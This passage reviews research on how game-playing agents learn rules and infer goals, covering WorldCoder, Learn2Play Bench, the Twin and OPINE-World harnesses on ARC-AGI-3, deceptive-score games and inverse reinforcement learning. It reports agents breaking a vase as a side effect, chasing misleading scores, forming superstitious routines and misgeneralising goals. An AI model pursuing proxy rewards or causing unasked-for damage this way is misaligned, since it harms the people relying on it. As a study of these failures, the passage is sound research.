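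The same exploration rule matters for safety. People and EMPA touched objects that immediately lost them the game only a handful of times, whereas Double DQN did so hundreds or thousands of times. But an agent that learns by touching one of everything has a reason to step on the vase even when it could walk around it. It will do so at least once, which is enough to cause all the possible damage if the room has only one vase.

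### Writing the rules as a program

A large language model can write hypotheses in an ordinary programming language, so no special-purpose language is needed. In *WorldCoder, a Model-Based LLM Agent*, Tang, Key and Ellis (2024) had GPT-4 write a Python program in which T̂ predicts the next state and R̂ predicts the reward and whether the episode has ended. A conventional planner then runs the program to choose actions, so the language model does not have to simulate the environment itself.

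The program must satisfy two constraints. Let D be the set of recorded transitions (s, a, s′, r, d), where s is the state, a the action, s′ the next state, r the reward, and d is 1 if the episode ended and 0 otherwise.

```
Consistency:  for every (s, a, r, s′, d) in D,
              T̂(s, a) = s′   and   R̂(s, a, s′) = (r, d)

Optimism:     there are actions a1, ..., an that, according to T̂,
              lead from the start s0 through s1, ..., sn, and
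              R̂(s(n−1), an, sn) = (r, 1) for some r > 0
```

Consistency requires the program to reproduce everything the agent has seen. Optimism requires the program to predict that some sequence of actions from the starting state ends the episode with a positive reward. Without optimism, a program that always predicts zero reward would be acceptable until the first win, and the planner would have no rewarding outcome to plan toward.

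The agent first takes at least ten random actions, then asks the language model for a program. If the program gets some recorded transitions wrong, the agent shows the model these counterexamples and asks for a repair. Several partly working versions usually accumulate. When choosing which to repair next, the agent favours versions that explain more of the data but still tries others, and it makes up to 50 repairs in total.

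Tang and colleagues describe a run in which the agent had to pick up a green box behind a locked door. In its first random moves only turning had any effect, so its first program treated the other actions as doing nothing. This fit the data but left no way to reach the box. To satisfy the optimism constraint, the language model made up a rule for moving forward, and the agent walked into the locked door. The agent then guessed that it could pick up a key by standing on it, found that the key blocked its way, and changed the rule so that it could pick up objects in front of it. Later it learned that it could not pick up the box while carrying the key. It had a correct model within 100 actions. Without the optimism constraint the agent failed, and a standard deep reinforcement learning algorithm was still failing after 300 million actions.

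When the agent follows an optimistic plan, either the plan succeeds or some step has a different result than predicted. That step is a counterexample that rules out at least the current program. The agent finds it within |S| moves, where |S| is the number of states, because the plan never needs to visit a state twice. If K is the largest number of observations that can each rule out something the others do not, the search needs at most |S| × (K + 1) actions.

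Tang and colleagues' argument doesn't fully support their claim that the agent finds the correct world model within this bound. A successful plan shows that the program was right about the states along the way, but the program may still be wrong about other states. The plans also start from s0, so an agent that gets stuck must be able to restart from there.

It is unclear how much of this is learning. On the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, the agent had a usable model after 50 actions, but Sokoban dates from 1982 and descriptions of it were almost certainly in GPT-4's training data. That knowledge was not enough by itself, because the model solved only 15% of basic levels when Tang and colleagues prompted it to reason and act one move at a time, without writing a program. Still, quick success on a familiar game doesn't show how well the agent would handle rules that nobody has written about.

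*PoE-World* (Piriyakulkij, Liang and colleagues, 2025) extended the approach beyond grid worlds to the Atari games Pong and Montezuma's Revenge. The language model writes many small programs instead of one large one, and each predicts a single regularity. The agent combines their predictions, giving more weight to the programs that fit its observations better. The combined model gives probabilities, so it can represent randomness.

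### Two repairs in the gem game

Suppose an agent like WorldCoder plays the gem game with the instruction "win the game". It sees a yellow square (the gem), a blue one (the vase) and a green one (the exit). To keep the example short, it has made only one move. It pressed "right", the player moved, the yellow square disappeared, and there was no reward. The language model might write this:

```python
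def transition(state, action):
    new = copy(state)
    new.player = neighbour(state.player, action)   # walls block movement
    if new.player == state.yellow:
        new.yellow = None                          # yellow disappears
    return new

def reward(state, action, new):
    won = new.player == new.green
    return (1, True) if won else (0, False)
```

The first function reproduces the recorded move. The second is a guess the agent had to make because, under optimism, something reachable must give a reward. The planner outputs a plan to go right three more times.

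On the first of those moves, the program predicts that the blue square will stay where it is. Instead it disappears. The agent returns this counterexample to the language model, which adds two lines to `transition`:

```python
    if new.player == state.blue:
        new.blue = None                            # blue disappears too
```

The program now fits both moves, the plan is unchanged, and the agent wins two moves later. The agent learned that vases break when it broke one. Its program had no rule about blue squares, so it predicted that stepping on one would do nothing, which amounts to assuming that unfamiliar things are safe to walk on.

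The `reward` function is still wrong, and only a distinguishing level, such as one with the gem in a side room, can expose it. There the agent expects `(1, True)` at the green square and gets `(0, False)`. The second repair changes one line:

```python
    won = new.player == new.green and new.yellow is None
```

After the first level, the agent had a perfect score but a wrong idea of the goal. Anyone who read its `reward` function then could have seen the mistake, because the function doesn't mention the yellow square. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of world models for language-model agents, describes this as one of the main advantages of writing world models as code, because people can inspect, replay and verify the model separately from the language model that wrote it. Unlike a score, a written reward function gives an evaluator direct evidence of what the agent takes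 the goal to be.

### Testing knowledge of the rules apart from winning

Most agents do not produce such a readable program, so evaluators need other ways to find out what an agent has learned. Winning is poor evidence, because an agent can win the first level of the gem game by pressing "right" four times without knowing what any of the squares do.

Asking the agent to predict the next state seems more direct, but an agent can score well by copying the current state, as Cropper and colleagues' do-nothing baseline showed. In *ScratchWorld*, Lin and Zhang (2026) criticize current evaluations of world models for the same weakness. These evaluations commonly score a prediction by its overlap with the true next state, and most of a typical state does not change. Lin and Zhang's benchmark runs projects in Scratch, a programming language for beginners, to obtain the correct answers. These include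 hidden variables and the chain of causes behind a change, which a model cannot get by copying the picture.

*Benchmarking World-Model Learning* (Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) presents WorldTest, a protocol that separates learning from testing. An agent first interacts with an environment that gives no reward, without knowing what the later test will involve. It then takes a scored test in a different but related environment. Because WorldTest scores only behaviour, it works for people, language models and any other learner, whatever form their knowledge takes.

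AutumnBench implements the protocol with 43 interactive grid worlds and 129 tasks of three kinds. In the gem game, a *masked-frame prediction* task might hide part of the picture during a recorded episode and require the agent to predict what is there. A *planning* task might require the agent to bring the player to the exit with the vase whole. A *change detection* task might alter a rule, so that the vase survives being stepped on, and require the agent to notice. An agent that had only memorised four presses of "right" would fail all three. The planning task also gives the agent its target, so a failure there cannot come from misunderstanding the goal.

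Warrier and colleagues tested 517 people and three leading models, which PPC Land's *MIT researchers expose major gaps in AI world understanding* lists as Claude 4 Sonnet, OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. People did better than all three models, and giving the models more computation helped only in some environments. The version presented at a 2026 conference, *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries*, compares five models, finds that people still did substantially better, and attributes the gap to differences in exploration. The three models in the first study date from 2025, before the jump in ARC-AGI-3 scores, so the size of the human lead is probably out of date. The design is less dated, but it deliberately gives no reward during exploration, so a high score doesn't show whether the agent could have inferred a goal.

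An agent can also predict how an environment behaves without understanding its rules. *DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann, Smith and colleagues, 2026) puts models in 22 simulated worlds with altered laws of physics, such as gravity that fades unusually fast or particles the model cannot see. The model places test particles, watches how they move, and then submits a program that predicts motion and a written explanation. To pass, it must predict the motion of new particles accurately and earn a high mark for its explanation, which another language model grades against a human-written rubric. The strongest of eleven models passed about half the worlds. The model with the most accurate predictions did not give the best explanations, and it gained less from extra rounds of experiments. Wiemann and colleagues suspect that it was fitting the data without revising its idea of how the world worked.

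They also ran a version in which the computer chose the experiments at random. The open-source models did about equally well either way, so they gained little from choosing their own experiments. This comparison measures the last step of the loop, choosing experiments, separately from the other steps, which an overall score cannot do.

### When the rules contradict common sense

A language model may do well in a "new" environment because the environment resembles one it has read about. Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026) tried to prevent this in *Learn2Play Bench* by designing 20 text games with rules that are new or run against common sense. In one, stealing a colleague's lunch gets the agent promoted and working hard does not. The agent knows the goal and sees a list of available actions, so it only has to learn the rules. It plays each game for five episodes, or ten for the five hardest games.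 Its weights stay fixed, so any improvement has to come from what it carries over from earlier episodes.

The table shows some of the results. A score of 100 is the best known or best possible result for a game. "Best" is the highest episode score in each trial, averaged over trials. "Average" is the average score over all episodes. "Gain" is the average score of the last two or three episodes minus that of the first two or three. Claude Code and OpenCode are harnesses.

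| Player | Best | Average | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top person on each game | 84.3 | 53.5 | +21.6 |
| Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code | 81.8 | 62.3 | +27.1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 in OpenCode | 80.1 | 61.0 | +23.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra in OpenCode | 76.2 | 56.1 | +23.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 in OpenCode | 74.5 | 53.8 | +21.3 |
| Kimi K3, full record of earlier episodes | 63.3 | 48.0 | +16.9 |
| Kimi K3, no memory of earlier episodes | 54.7 | 31.9 | +0.3 |
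| Average of all people | 43.6 | 31.2 | +10.4 |

The two Kimi K3 rows are the clearest evidence of learning. The model gained about 17 points when it had the full record of earlier episodes, but barely improved when it had no memory of them.

Li and colleagues emphasise that the top people scored higher than any agent. This comparison favours people, because the first row takes the best of 21 to 30 players on each game, chosen after the fact, while the agents' figures average three trials. The average participant scored lower than ten of the eleven models tested in OpenCode. People did seem to vary their approach more than agents. The top three players on each game followed 13 of their 39 drops in score (33%) with a personal record, compared with 22% for agents, although 39 drops is a small sample.

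The logs show several ways in which learning went wrong, including drawing too broad a rule from one failure. In GemForge, where players fuse ingredients into gems, one agent wrote summaries of its experience for later episodes. After a single failed fusion of two advanced gems, it wrote in its notes never to attempt any fusion at that level. It scored 83 out of a possible 791 in each of the last three episodes. An agent that keeps the original record can check that such a rule rests on one attempt. With Kimi K3, keeping the full record beat every method that condensed it into lessons, but with Claude Opus 5, some of those methods did better than the full record.

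In ten of the games, the characters, objects or layout change between episodes while the underlying rules stay the same. These changes help distinguish agents that have learned a rule from those that only remember what worked. Claude Sonnet 5 improved by 4.9 points per episode when the same situation kept returning but by only 2.2 when it changed, while Claude Opus 5 improved by 4.1 and 3.5 points respectively. In a game about pleasing successive bosses, Opus 5 applied what it had learned from earlier bosses to new ones, while Sonnet 5 tested each new boss's preferences from scratch. In a game about choosing dishes for a king, GPT-5 Mini repeatedly served whatever was first on the menu, even after the menu changed.

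An agent can also know the rules and still score badly. In Haunted Inn, Opus 5 correctly stated which guests could not have which rooms, then filled the safe rooms too early and had nowhere to put a later guest. Learn2Play scores therefore depend on both rule knowledge and planning. Li and colleagues labeled evidence of rule discovery in each game but chose not to total the labels, because the criteria did not separate finding a rule from using it successfully.

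### Where a model that fits the past can fail

WorldCoder's consistency constraint applies only to transitions in D, so many programs can satisfy it while differing on other transitions. In the program produced by the first repair in the gem game, the blue square disappears whenever the player steps on it. A program in which it disappears only when the player enters from the left fits D equally well. The two differ only when the player comes down from the top row, which the agent has never done. To decide between them, the agent has to notice this difference and enter the square from above, but it has no reason to if it already has a winning plan. GemForge shows the same problem in an agent that had a reason to check but convinced itself not to.

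Language models often fill such gaps sensibly because they have read about many games and everyday objects such as vases. That knowledge helps when a new environment resembles familiar ones, but it would also lead a player in the Learn2Play office to start by working hard.

Most of these methods and tests also assume that the same action in the same state always has the same result. The games in Cropper and colleagues' work and in Learn2Play Bench are deterministic, and WorldCoder works only in deterministic worlds. EMPA can model objects that wander at random, but it assumes that each kind of collision always has the same effect. This assumption makes learning fast, because a single counterexample is enough to reject a rule.

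Randomness can make the consistency constraint impossible to satisfy, because two recorded transitions may share a state and action but have different next states, and T̂ can return only one. Hidden information has the same effect, because states that look identical may differ. DiscoverPhysics partly relaxes the assumption of a deterministic, fully observed environment by adding noise to the agent's observations, and PoE-World does so by predicting probabilities.

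Assuming that the environment is deterministic is also risky when objects can break. Suppose the vase broke one time in five when stepped on. An agent that stepped on it once would probably see it survive, and a deterministic world model would turn that one observation into a rule that vases are safe to step on. The agent would then walk across the vase whenever that was the shorter route.

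## Working out what counts as winning

An agent that has the wrong rules usually finds out within a few moves, because the screen changes in a way it did not predict. If it has the wrong goal, it may predict every change correctly and still not win. Skoutnev and colleagues graded 11,557 actions taken by Twin, a system that learned the 25 public ARC-AGI-3 games by writing each one as a program. Every action was an example of how a game responds, but only 179, or about one in 65, completed a level.

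An agent could use the other 11,378 states only to rule goals out. Ruling out one state leaves most guesses possible, so an agent that relied on elimination alone would need a lot of luck. Good players start by guessing what the goal of a game like this probably is.

### What people expect of a new game

Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, measured how much people's guesses depend on how objects look. They built a platform game in which the player has to take a key and then reach a door while avoiding enemies and spikes. They told players to finish as quickly as possible, but not what finishing required. They then redrew the game in several ways, without changing its layout or win condition, and had 120 new people play each version.

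| What the new pictures hid or changed | Minutes to finish | Deaths | Game states visited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (original game) | 1.8 | 3.3 | 3,011 |
| What each object is (plain coloured blocks) | 4.3 | 11.1 | 7,205 |
| Which surfaces one can stand on or climb | 4.7 | 10.7 | 7,031 |
| What each object is, by swapping (enemies drawn as coins, the key as spikes) | 6.1 | 13.7 | 9,400 |
| Which platforms and ladders are alike | 7.6 | 14.8 | 11,715 |
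| Where the objects are (decoy blocks everywhere) | 7.7 | 20.2 | 12,232 |
| All the cues about objects at once | 20 | 40 | about nine times the original |

The times mix several kinds of difficulty, because a player who can't recognise a spike also has to learn which objects are deadly. The order in which players reached the key and the door is better evidence about goals. In the original game, nearly everyone reached the key first. When the key and door were both drawn as plain blocks, only 42 of the 120 players did. The layout was identical, so players of the original must have worked out from the pictures that the key came first.

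Players took longer with misleading pictures (6.1 minutes with swapped objects) than with uninformative ones (4.3 minutes with plain blocks). In the original game, players stayed safe largely by recognising danger on sight. When they couldn't do that, they learned what was dangerous by dying.

Dubey and colleagues trained a reinforcement learning agent, which had no such expectations, on redrawn versions of a smaller game. Its performance changed significantly only when similar things no longer looked alike. It also needed about four million actions to solve a game that people finished in about 3,000.

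Expectations can also lead players to stop exploring too early. In another small game, 30 people saw a robot and a princess, assumed the princess was the goal and went straight to her, which ended the game. They missed rewards hidden in space that looked empty, and an agent moving at random collected almost four times as much reward. It is hard to call this a mistake, because the players correctly guessed what the designer of such a picture would normally want, and nothing on the screen suggested otherwise.

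ARC-AGI-3 games look more like the version with plain blocks, but people still form goals early. *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (2026) recorded players thinking aloud. One player of the game TU93 picked out a green location as a possible goal before reaching it. A player of BP35 thought something was a teleport pipe like those in the Mario games, then rejected the idea and tried another route. These two examples don't show how often players guess correctly. The instructions also matter. Players of the games in *DiG-bench* (2026) have to discover the rules, but they are told in advance how levels, lives and steps are organised, so they know from the start that they have levels to complete and lives to lose.

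People also invent goals that no designer had in mind. *Goals as Reward-Producing Programs* (2024) collected single-player games that people made up and translated each into a program that scores a record of behaviour. Inventing a goal is a different ability from finding someone else's, and *ARC-AGI-3* blurs the two. It lists "goal-setting" among the four abilities it tests and defines it as identifying "interesting or desirable future states without explicit instructions". A player of the gem game who decides to visit every floor tile meets that definition, but scores only if they also happen to carry the gem to the exit.

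### Easy levels and failed guesses

Opening levels are often easy enough to win without a clear idea of the goal, and the win then provides a first positive example. In Skoutnev and colleagues' action counts for the 25 public games, people took a median of 30 actions on the first level. The agent in *OPINE-World* (Courtis, Li and Sanner, 2026) cleared all 25 first levels, and 24 of them without the component that guided its exploration. The full agent cleared the seventh level in only 11 of the 16 games that have one.

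An agent can also learn from a wrong guess about the goal, whether or not it has won a level yet. On a later level of the game sp80, OPINE-World planned to fill three cups. It filled all three at once, but the level did not end. The agent noted that it had not run out of moves, since it had about 84 left, and concluded that filling the cups was not the win condition.

That inference is safe only if nothing else is missing. In another game, cn04, a version of the agent without guided exploration had already won several levels when it tried to fit seven "feet" exactly onto seven targets. It succeeded, got no reward and recorded the approach as falsified. Fewer than 50 steps later, it was fitting the pieces together again. Courtis and colleagues attribute the failure to an interaction that the agent never discovered. An agent can fail to get a reward because its goal is wrong or because the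 right goal needs one more action that it doesn't know about.

### How Twin tests a goal it has never seen

Twin is a harness for a coding agent, here OpenAI's Codex running the model GPT-5.6 Sol. The agent receives each frame as 64 rows of 64 numbers and writes a Python program with two functions:

```python
step(grid, action) -> grid       # what the action will do
goal_reached(grid) -> bool       # whether this grid wins the level
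```

At first `step` returns the grid unchanged and `goal_reached` rejects every grid. After each action, the harness adds the result to a log. It then runs `step` on every logged transition and blocks further actions until the program reproduces all of them, cell by cell. WorldCoder also required its program to fit past transitions, but Twin requires this before every action.

Once the program passes, a planner uses it to search for the shortest series of actions leading to a grid that `goal_reached` accepts. It looks up to eight actions ahead and examines at most 20,000 states. The harness then submits the plan one action at a time and stops if a real frame differs from the predicted one.

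Working out the goal goes smoothly in the game ft09. The board contains tiles and small keys, and each key shows which colours the tiles around it should have. Clicking a tile changes its colour, and the level ends when every tile has the right one. The player is told none of this and can click any of 4,096 cells.

The agent's saved code shows that, before its first click, it had already guessed the rule that clicking a tile switches it between two colours. The first click did as predicted but also changed two cells in a bar along the bottom. The agent worked out that the bar counts down the remaining actions and added a rule for it. Its first proposed goal was to make a card's tiles match its key, and the level ended on the agent's fourth action, compared with 43 actions for people.

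In harder games the agent may have a program that fits everything it has seen but no goal it can plan toward. The harness then searches the program for reachable states that look like progress, going up to 14 actions ahead and examining at most 30,000 states. It looks for five signs, in this order:

- a colour disappears completely;
- a new colour appears;
- at least five cells change within one small area while the rest stay the same;
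- more than a quarter of the grid changes at once;
- failing those, the grid is as different as possible from the present one.

It keeps the best example of each sign and prefers states that take fewer actions to reach. The coding agent then rewrites `goal_reached` to describe what distinguishes the top candidate. This function is a *tentative goal predicate*, a yes-or-no test that the agent adopts to find out whether the test is right.

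Two filters remove bad candidates before the agent uses any actions to test them. ARC-AGI-3 replaces the winning frame when a level ends, so the log contains only non-winning frames, and the predicate must reject all of them. The harness also excludes any candidate state that the agent has already reached without winning. The released version of Twin enforces the check against the log, but in the runs that Skoutnev and colleagues report, the agent had only a prompt instruction to apply it.

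The agent then carries out the plan, which can end in three ways:

- If the level ends, the agent keeps the goal and marks it as confirmed.
- If the agent reaches exactly the state it aimed for and the level continues, the harness rules out that candidate permanently.
- If a frame differs from the prediction on the way, the agent has learned that its rules are wrong. It repairs them and keeps the goal as an open guess.

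Distinguishing the last two cases keeps the agent from discarding a good goal because of an inaccurate map. Permanent exclusion still depends on the frame showing everything relevant, and Skoutnev and colleagues say that Twin does not handle variables that no frame shows.

When the search finds no candidates at all, the agent tries one control or click that it has not used before.

### The same search in the gem game

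Suppose Twin plays the gem game from the earlier sections. It moves right once, and the yellow square (the gem) disappears. It now has a general rule that coloured squares disappear when the player steps on them.

The goal cannot be "the yellow square is gone", because the square is already gone in the current frame and the level has not ended. The search finds two more colours that could disappear, the blue of the vase and the green of the exit. The vase is one step away and the exit is three, so Twin tries the vase first. The vase breaks but the level continues, so the harness rules out the disappearance of blue as the goal. Twin then walks to the exit and wins.

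This is sensible play, but it destroys a vase. The first sign on the list is that a colour disappears, which in many games means the player has collected something but can equally mean the player has destroyed something. A harness that counts only actions doesn't distinguish between the two.

### How far Twin got

Twin completed 23 of the 25 public games and cleared 179 of their 183 levels. The benchmark's score combines how many levels an agent completes with how few actions it takes compared with first-time human players. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 with no harness, 61.1 in the ordinary Codex harness and 93.3 with Twin. Skoutnev and colleagues took the 7.8 from the benchmark's leaderboard, but OpenAI's own run of the model without a harness scored 13.3.

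These games are all public, so the results don't show how Twin would do on the games that the ARC Prize Foundation withholds. Skoutnev and colleagues disabled web search, checked the logs for attempts to read forbidden files, and used a model whose training data ends in February 2026, a month before the games came out. These precautions prevent the model from knowing the answers, but people could still design a harness around the public games.

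Twin's first guess at the goal was right on 156 of the 179 levels it cleared (87.2%). Skoutnev and colleagues describe these goals as inferred "before any reward", but on 154 of the 179 levels Twin had already won at least once in the same game, and it keeps its program and log from one level to the next. Only the 25 opening levels test whether it can guess a goal with no earlier win to learn from, and all 23 wrong guesses could have been on those levels. Twin finished the opening levels in a median of 16 actions, which suggests that it guessed much better than that.

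"Right" here also means only that the guess completed the level. Twin's guess won the first level of ft09 but was the wrong goal. The agent noticed this on the second level, when `goal_reached` accepted the new board before the agent had solved it. Skoutnev and colleagues say the function had memorised a picture of one finished board. The agent rewrote the function to require that no tile on the board break any key's demand.

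The comparison between 61.1 and 93.3 uses the same model and coding agent, so the harness explains the difference. But Skoutnev and colleagues removed the written world model, the replay check, the goal search, the planner and the stopping rule all at once, so their experiment can't show how much the goal search contributed. Measuring that would require keeping the rest of Twin and letting the agent choose goals without the search.

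The ordinary harness beat Twin on one game, sc25, by 44.8 to 32.7. A hidden countdown on the fourth level limited how many guesses an agent could test, which made careful testing a poor strategy. Twin used 647 of its 701 actions on that level without finishing it.

### Goals that Twin got wrong

Twin left an unusually detailed record of its mistakes about goals. Before each action, the harness stored the predicted next frame and whether `goal_reached` accepted that frame. Each acceptance was a prediction that the action would finish the level, and nobody could change it afterwards.

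| Prediction before the action | Level ended | Level continued |
|---|---|---|
| This action will win | 138 | 508 |
| This action will not win | 41 | 10,870 |

The programs predicted 77% of the wins, but only 21% of the wins they predicted came true. The false alarms were spread almost evenly through the levels, not concentrated just before the end, so `goal_reached` wasn't merely triggering a little early. The functions relied on features that winning states share with many other states.

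Skoutnev and colleagues conclude that the agent learns how a game behaves more reliably than it learns what winning is. They compare the 21% for the goal functions with the programs' 79.4% success at predicting the next frame, but those percentages measure different things. The goal functions were right about 95% of actions, though a function that never predicted a win would have been right about 98%. Wins are so rare that no single percentage compares the two kinds of knowledge well.

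The rules were not perfect either. The final programs predicted the whole next frame 70.1% of the time when tested on actions the agent had not tried in states it had visited. For the game wa30, the figure was 9.9%, although Twin won all nine levels with the maximum score.

Failures in particular games are better evidence that goals were the harder part. In sp80 the program predicted 92.3% of frames correctly, but Twin spent 928 actions on the sixth level and never finished it. False alarms also made plans end too early, because the planner stops at the first state that `goal_reached` accepts. When Skoutnev and colleagues had the final programs plan the last few moves of each level, games with more false alarms tended to have more failed plans. In sp80, five plans stopped one button press too soon.

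An evaluator may not be able to read an agent's goal from its code. In the game bp35, the next level loads as soon as the player touches the exit, so no single frame marks a win. After 65 false alarms, the agent rewrote `goal_reached` to reject every frame, and then completed six more levels. It presumably had some idea of its goal, but an evaluator would not have found it in that function.

### Waiting for the first win

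Like Twin, OPINE-World writes the game as a program and checks it against everything it has seen, but it handles goals in a different order. It also keeps notes in ordinary language, which can hold several possible goals and unanswered questions at once. The language model can act on those notes from the beginning. Until the agent has completed a level, though, the planner cannot search the program for a route to a win, and the agent mostly explores.

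OPINE-World records how each kind of object has responded to each action, and prioritizes exploring combinations that it has rarely tried or that have had mixed results. In a game without chance, mixed results mean that the agent has overlooked something. For example, a wall may explain why "right" only sometimes moves the player.

OPINE-World scored 78.4 on the same public games with Claude Opus 4.8 and 84.3 with GPT-5.5. Opus 4.8 alone scored 1.5. When OPINE-World ran with Opus 4.8 but without guided exploration, its score fell to 58.2 and it completed 12 games instead of 20. Courtis and colleagues compared the full and reduced versions on nine games in which the two completed different numbers of levels. The full version discovered 920 distinct effects and the reduced one 449, but both wrote correct rules for nearly everything they saw. The reduced version failed because it did not find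 the evidence, and an agent can't aim for a goal that depends on something it has never seen happen.

Guessing early should save the most actions on opening levels, where OPINE-World has to win before its planner can help. Twin needed fewer actions than OPINE-World with Opus 4.8 on 22 of the 25 opening levels, and 444 in total compared with 744. This is only weak evidence for guessing early, because the two systems used different models and differ in many other ways.

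OPINE-World also completed sp80 and sc25, the two games that Twin did not. Zeng and colleagues' system, Schema, cleared all 25 games, so neither of these two is beyond current models.

### Scores that point the wrong way

A running score can reveal much of the goal, as in the GVGAI game WaterPuzzle, but it can also lead an agent away from the goal. In *Deceptive Games*, Anderson, Stephenson and colleagues (2018) designed several games with misleading scores and tested 36 programs on them, most from the GVGAI competitions. Each program had full access to the game's rules through a simulator, but very little time to look ahead.

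In SisterSaviour, scorpions guard three hostages. The player gets two points for killing a hostage and one for rescuing a hostage. It can hurt the scorpions only after rescuing all three hostages, and each scorpion is then worth 14 points. Killing any hostage therefore scores more immediately but loses the game, because the player can never defeat the scorpions. A player that kills all three hostages gets six points before losing. A player that rescues all three has only three points, but reaches 17 after defeating the first scorpion.

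The programs made the better choice in 14 of 360 runs. Anderson and colleagues then ran 25 of the programs for longer and classified them by their main method. The table shows the results for the four largest categories, where "success" means reaching the score the researchers considered rational for the level.

| Type of program | Runs per level | SisterSaviour | WaferThinMints, no exit | WaferThinMints, with exit |
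|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portfolio (switches between methods) | 120 | 3% | 83% | 50% |
| Genetic algorithm (evolves action sequences) | 100 | 1% | 100% | 1% |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 60 | 0% | 60% | 33% |
| Other tree search | 60 | 20% | 67% | 0% |

In WaferThinMints, each of the first nine mints the player eats earns a point, and the tenth kills the player. A program that looks one step ahead can predict this. Some otherwise capable programs never succeeded, and Anderson and colleagues suspect that they had inferred from the first nine mints that all mints are good.

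The last column is harder to interpret. When the level had an exit, most programs took it before collecting nine points. Anderson and colleagues count this as falling into a trap, but those programs had won the game. Whether they were deceived depends on whether the aim was to win or to score, and the programs were not told which. SisterSaviour does not have this ambiguity, because its tempting points lead to a loss.

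### Learning the wrong lesson from points

Programs that learn from a score over many games can be misled more thoroughly. In *"Superstition" in the Network* (2019), Bontrager, Khalifa and colleagues trained A2C, a standard deep reinforcement learning algorithm, on four of these games without a simulator. A2C found the best strategy on only one level of one game.

In Flower, a seed is worth nothing at first but grows into a flower worth ten points. The agent's score rose while it was learning where the flowers were. With more practice, its score fell because it collected the seeds before they had time to grow. It was getting better at collecting quickly, which had only seemed to be the goal.

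In Invest, the player can give points to three bankers and get more back later. One banker takes three points and returns five after 30 time steps. The trained agents used only this banker. Each time they gave it points, they ran to a far corner and waited for the return, although they could have reinvested sooner by staying next to the banker. The run happened to take about as long as the banker took to return the points. Bontrager and colleagues compare this to the psychologist B. F. Skinner's pigeons, which were fed at regular intervals and developed odd rituals as if these produced the food.

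The agent always went to the corner and the money always came, so it never saw evidence that the trip was unnecessary. It could have found this out by staying put once, but it had already learned a routine that worked.

These experiments date from 2018 and 2019, and they are poor evidence about how a current model would play because their programs had no language model and no general knowledge about hostages or bankers. High scores on ARC-AGI-3 don't show how a current model would respond to points, because its games don't award any. The closest evidence in the work on ARC-AGI-3 is that OPINE-World gave up on filling the three cups in sp80 after it saw that plausible goal fail. If the game had awarded points for each cup, the agent would have had a reason to keep filling them.

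## When the evidence fits more than one goal

In the gem game, the first win fits both "reach the exit" and "bring the gem to the exit". Bayes' rule shows how much the agent has learned from that win.

Suppose the agent gives "exit" a probability of 0.6 before it plays, because many games end at an exit, and gives "gem to exit" the remaining 0.4. It then arrives at the exit with the gem and the level ends. Both goals predicted this with certainty, so:

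```
P(exit | win) =            P(win | exit) × 0.6
                -----------------------------------------------
                P(win | exit) × 0.6 + P(win | gem to exit) × 0.4

              = (1 × 0.6) / (1 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.4)  =  0.6
```

The probabilities are where they started. A hundred more wins on this level would leave them there too.

To make progress, the agent needs a level on which it can reach the exit without the gem. Here the gem lies in a side room, and there is no vase:

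```
#  .  .  .  #
P  .  .  .  X
#  G  #  #  #
```

Suppose the agent walks straight to the exit and the level continues. This result had a probability of 0 if the goal was "exit" and 1 if it was "gem to exit", so the agent's belief in "exit" falls from 0.6 to 0. If the level had ended, that belief would have risen to 1.

Dropping to exactly 0 is too confident if the agent may have missed something, such as a button it also has to press. Suppose it allows a 5% chance that the level would continue even if reaching the exit is part of the goal. Its belief in "exit" then falls to (0.6 × 0.05) / (0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 1), or about 0.07, so it can still return to the idea later.

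The agent learns this only by trying the exit without the gem. If it collects the gem first, it wins again and its beliefs stay at 0.6 and 0.4.

Language models sometimes reason this way without a formula. *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (2026) gave a model some observed actions from block-stacking problems and a list of the actor's possible goals. In one case, the only observed action favoured no goal over the others, and the model rated all the goals equally likely. In another, it narrowed 21 goals to 8 and was wrong, because it focused on a block that hardly mattered to the true goal.

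### Inferring a goal from behaviour

An evaluator has a similar problem, because they must infer from an agent's moves what it was trying to do. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell formalised this problem in 2000 in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. Ordinary reinforcement learning is a search for the best behaviour under a given reward function. The inverse problem is to find the reward function from observed behaviour, assuming that behaviour is the best available.

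Observed behaviour always fits more than one reward function. A reward of zero for everything fits whatever the evaluator saw, because it makes every behaviour optimal. Four moves to the right in the original gem game also fit a reward for reaching the exit, a reward for bringing the gem there, and a reward for getting as far right as possible. Ng and Russell proposed choosing a reward function under which the observed behaviour beats the alternatives by as much as possible. This rules out the all-zero reward, but on the original level it doesn't distinguish reaching the exit from bringing the gem there, because both rewards are the same for everything the player can do.

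Some of this ambiguity is harmless. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* uses a distinction from Amin and Singh. Two reward functions are *representationally* unidentifiable when they have different numbers but rank behaviour identically, as when one is double the other. No level could separate them, and there is no need to, because they imply the same behaviour everywhere. Two reward functions are *experimentally* unidentifiable when they imply the same behaviour in the situations observed so far but different behaviour elsewhere. "Exit" and "gem to exit" are experimentally unidentifiable on the original level, and adding the side room makes it possible to tell them apart.

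### Rewards that differ only on paper

*Potential-based shaping* produces a less obvious harmless difference. Designers often add bonuses to a reward to speed up an agent's learning, but a careless bonus can change the goal. Klassen's lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), describe an experiment with a simulated bicycle. The experimenters rewarded the agent for riding towards its destination but did not penalise it for riding away, so it rode in circles around the starting point.

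Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed how to avoid this. The designer assigns each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and pays the agent for the change in potential:

```
R'(s, a, s') = R(s, a, s') + γΦ(s') − Φ(s)
```

R is the original reward and R' the new one. The discount γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Moving to a state with a higher potential earns a bonus, and moving back costs about as much, so a bicycle can no longer profit from circling. Adding up the bonuses along any path shows why the best policy stays the same:

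```
[γΦ(s1) − Φ(s0)] + γ[γΦ(s2) − Φ(s1)] + γ²[γΦ(s3) − Φ(s2)] + ...  =  −Φ(s0)
```

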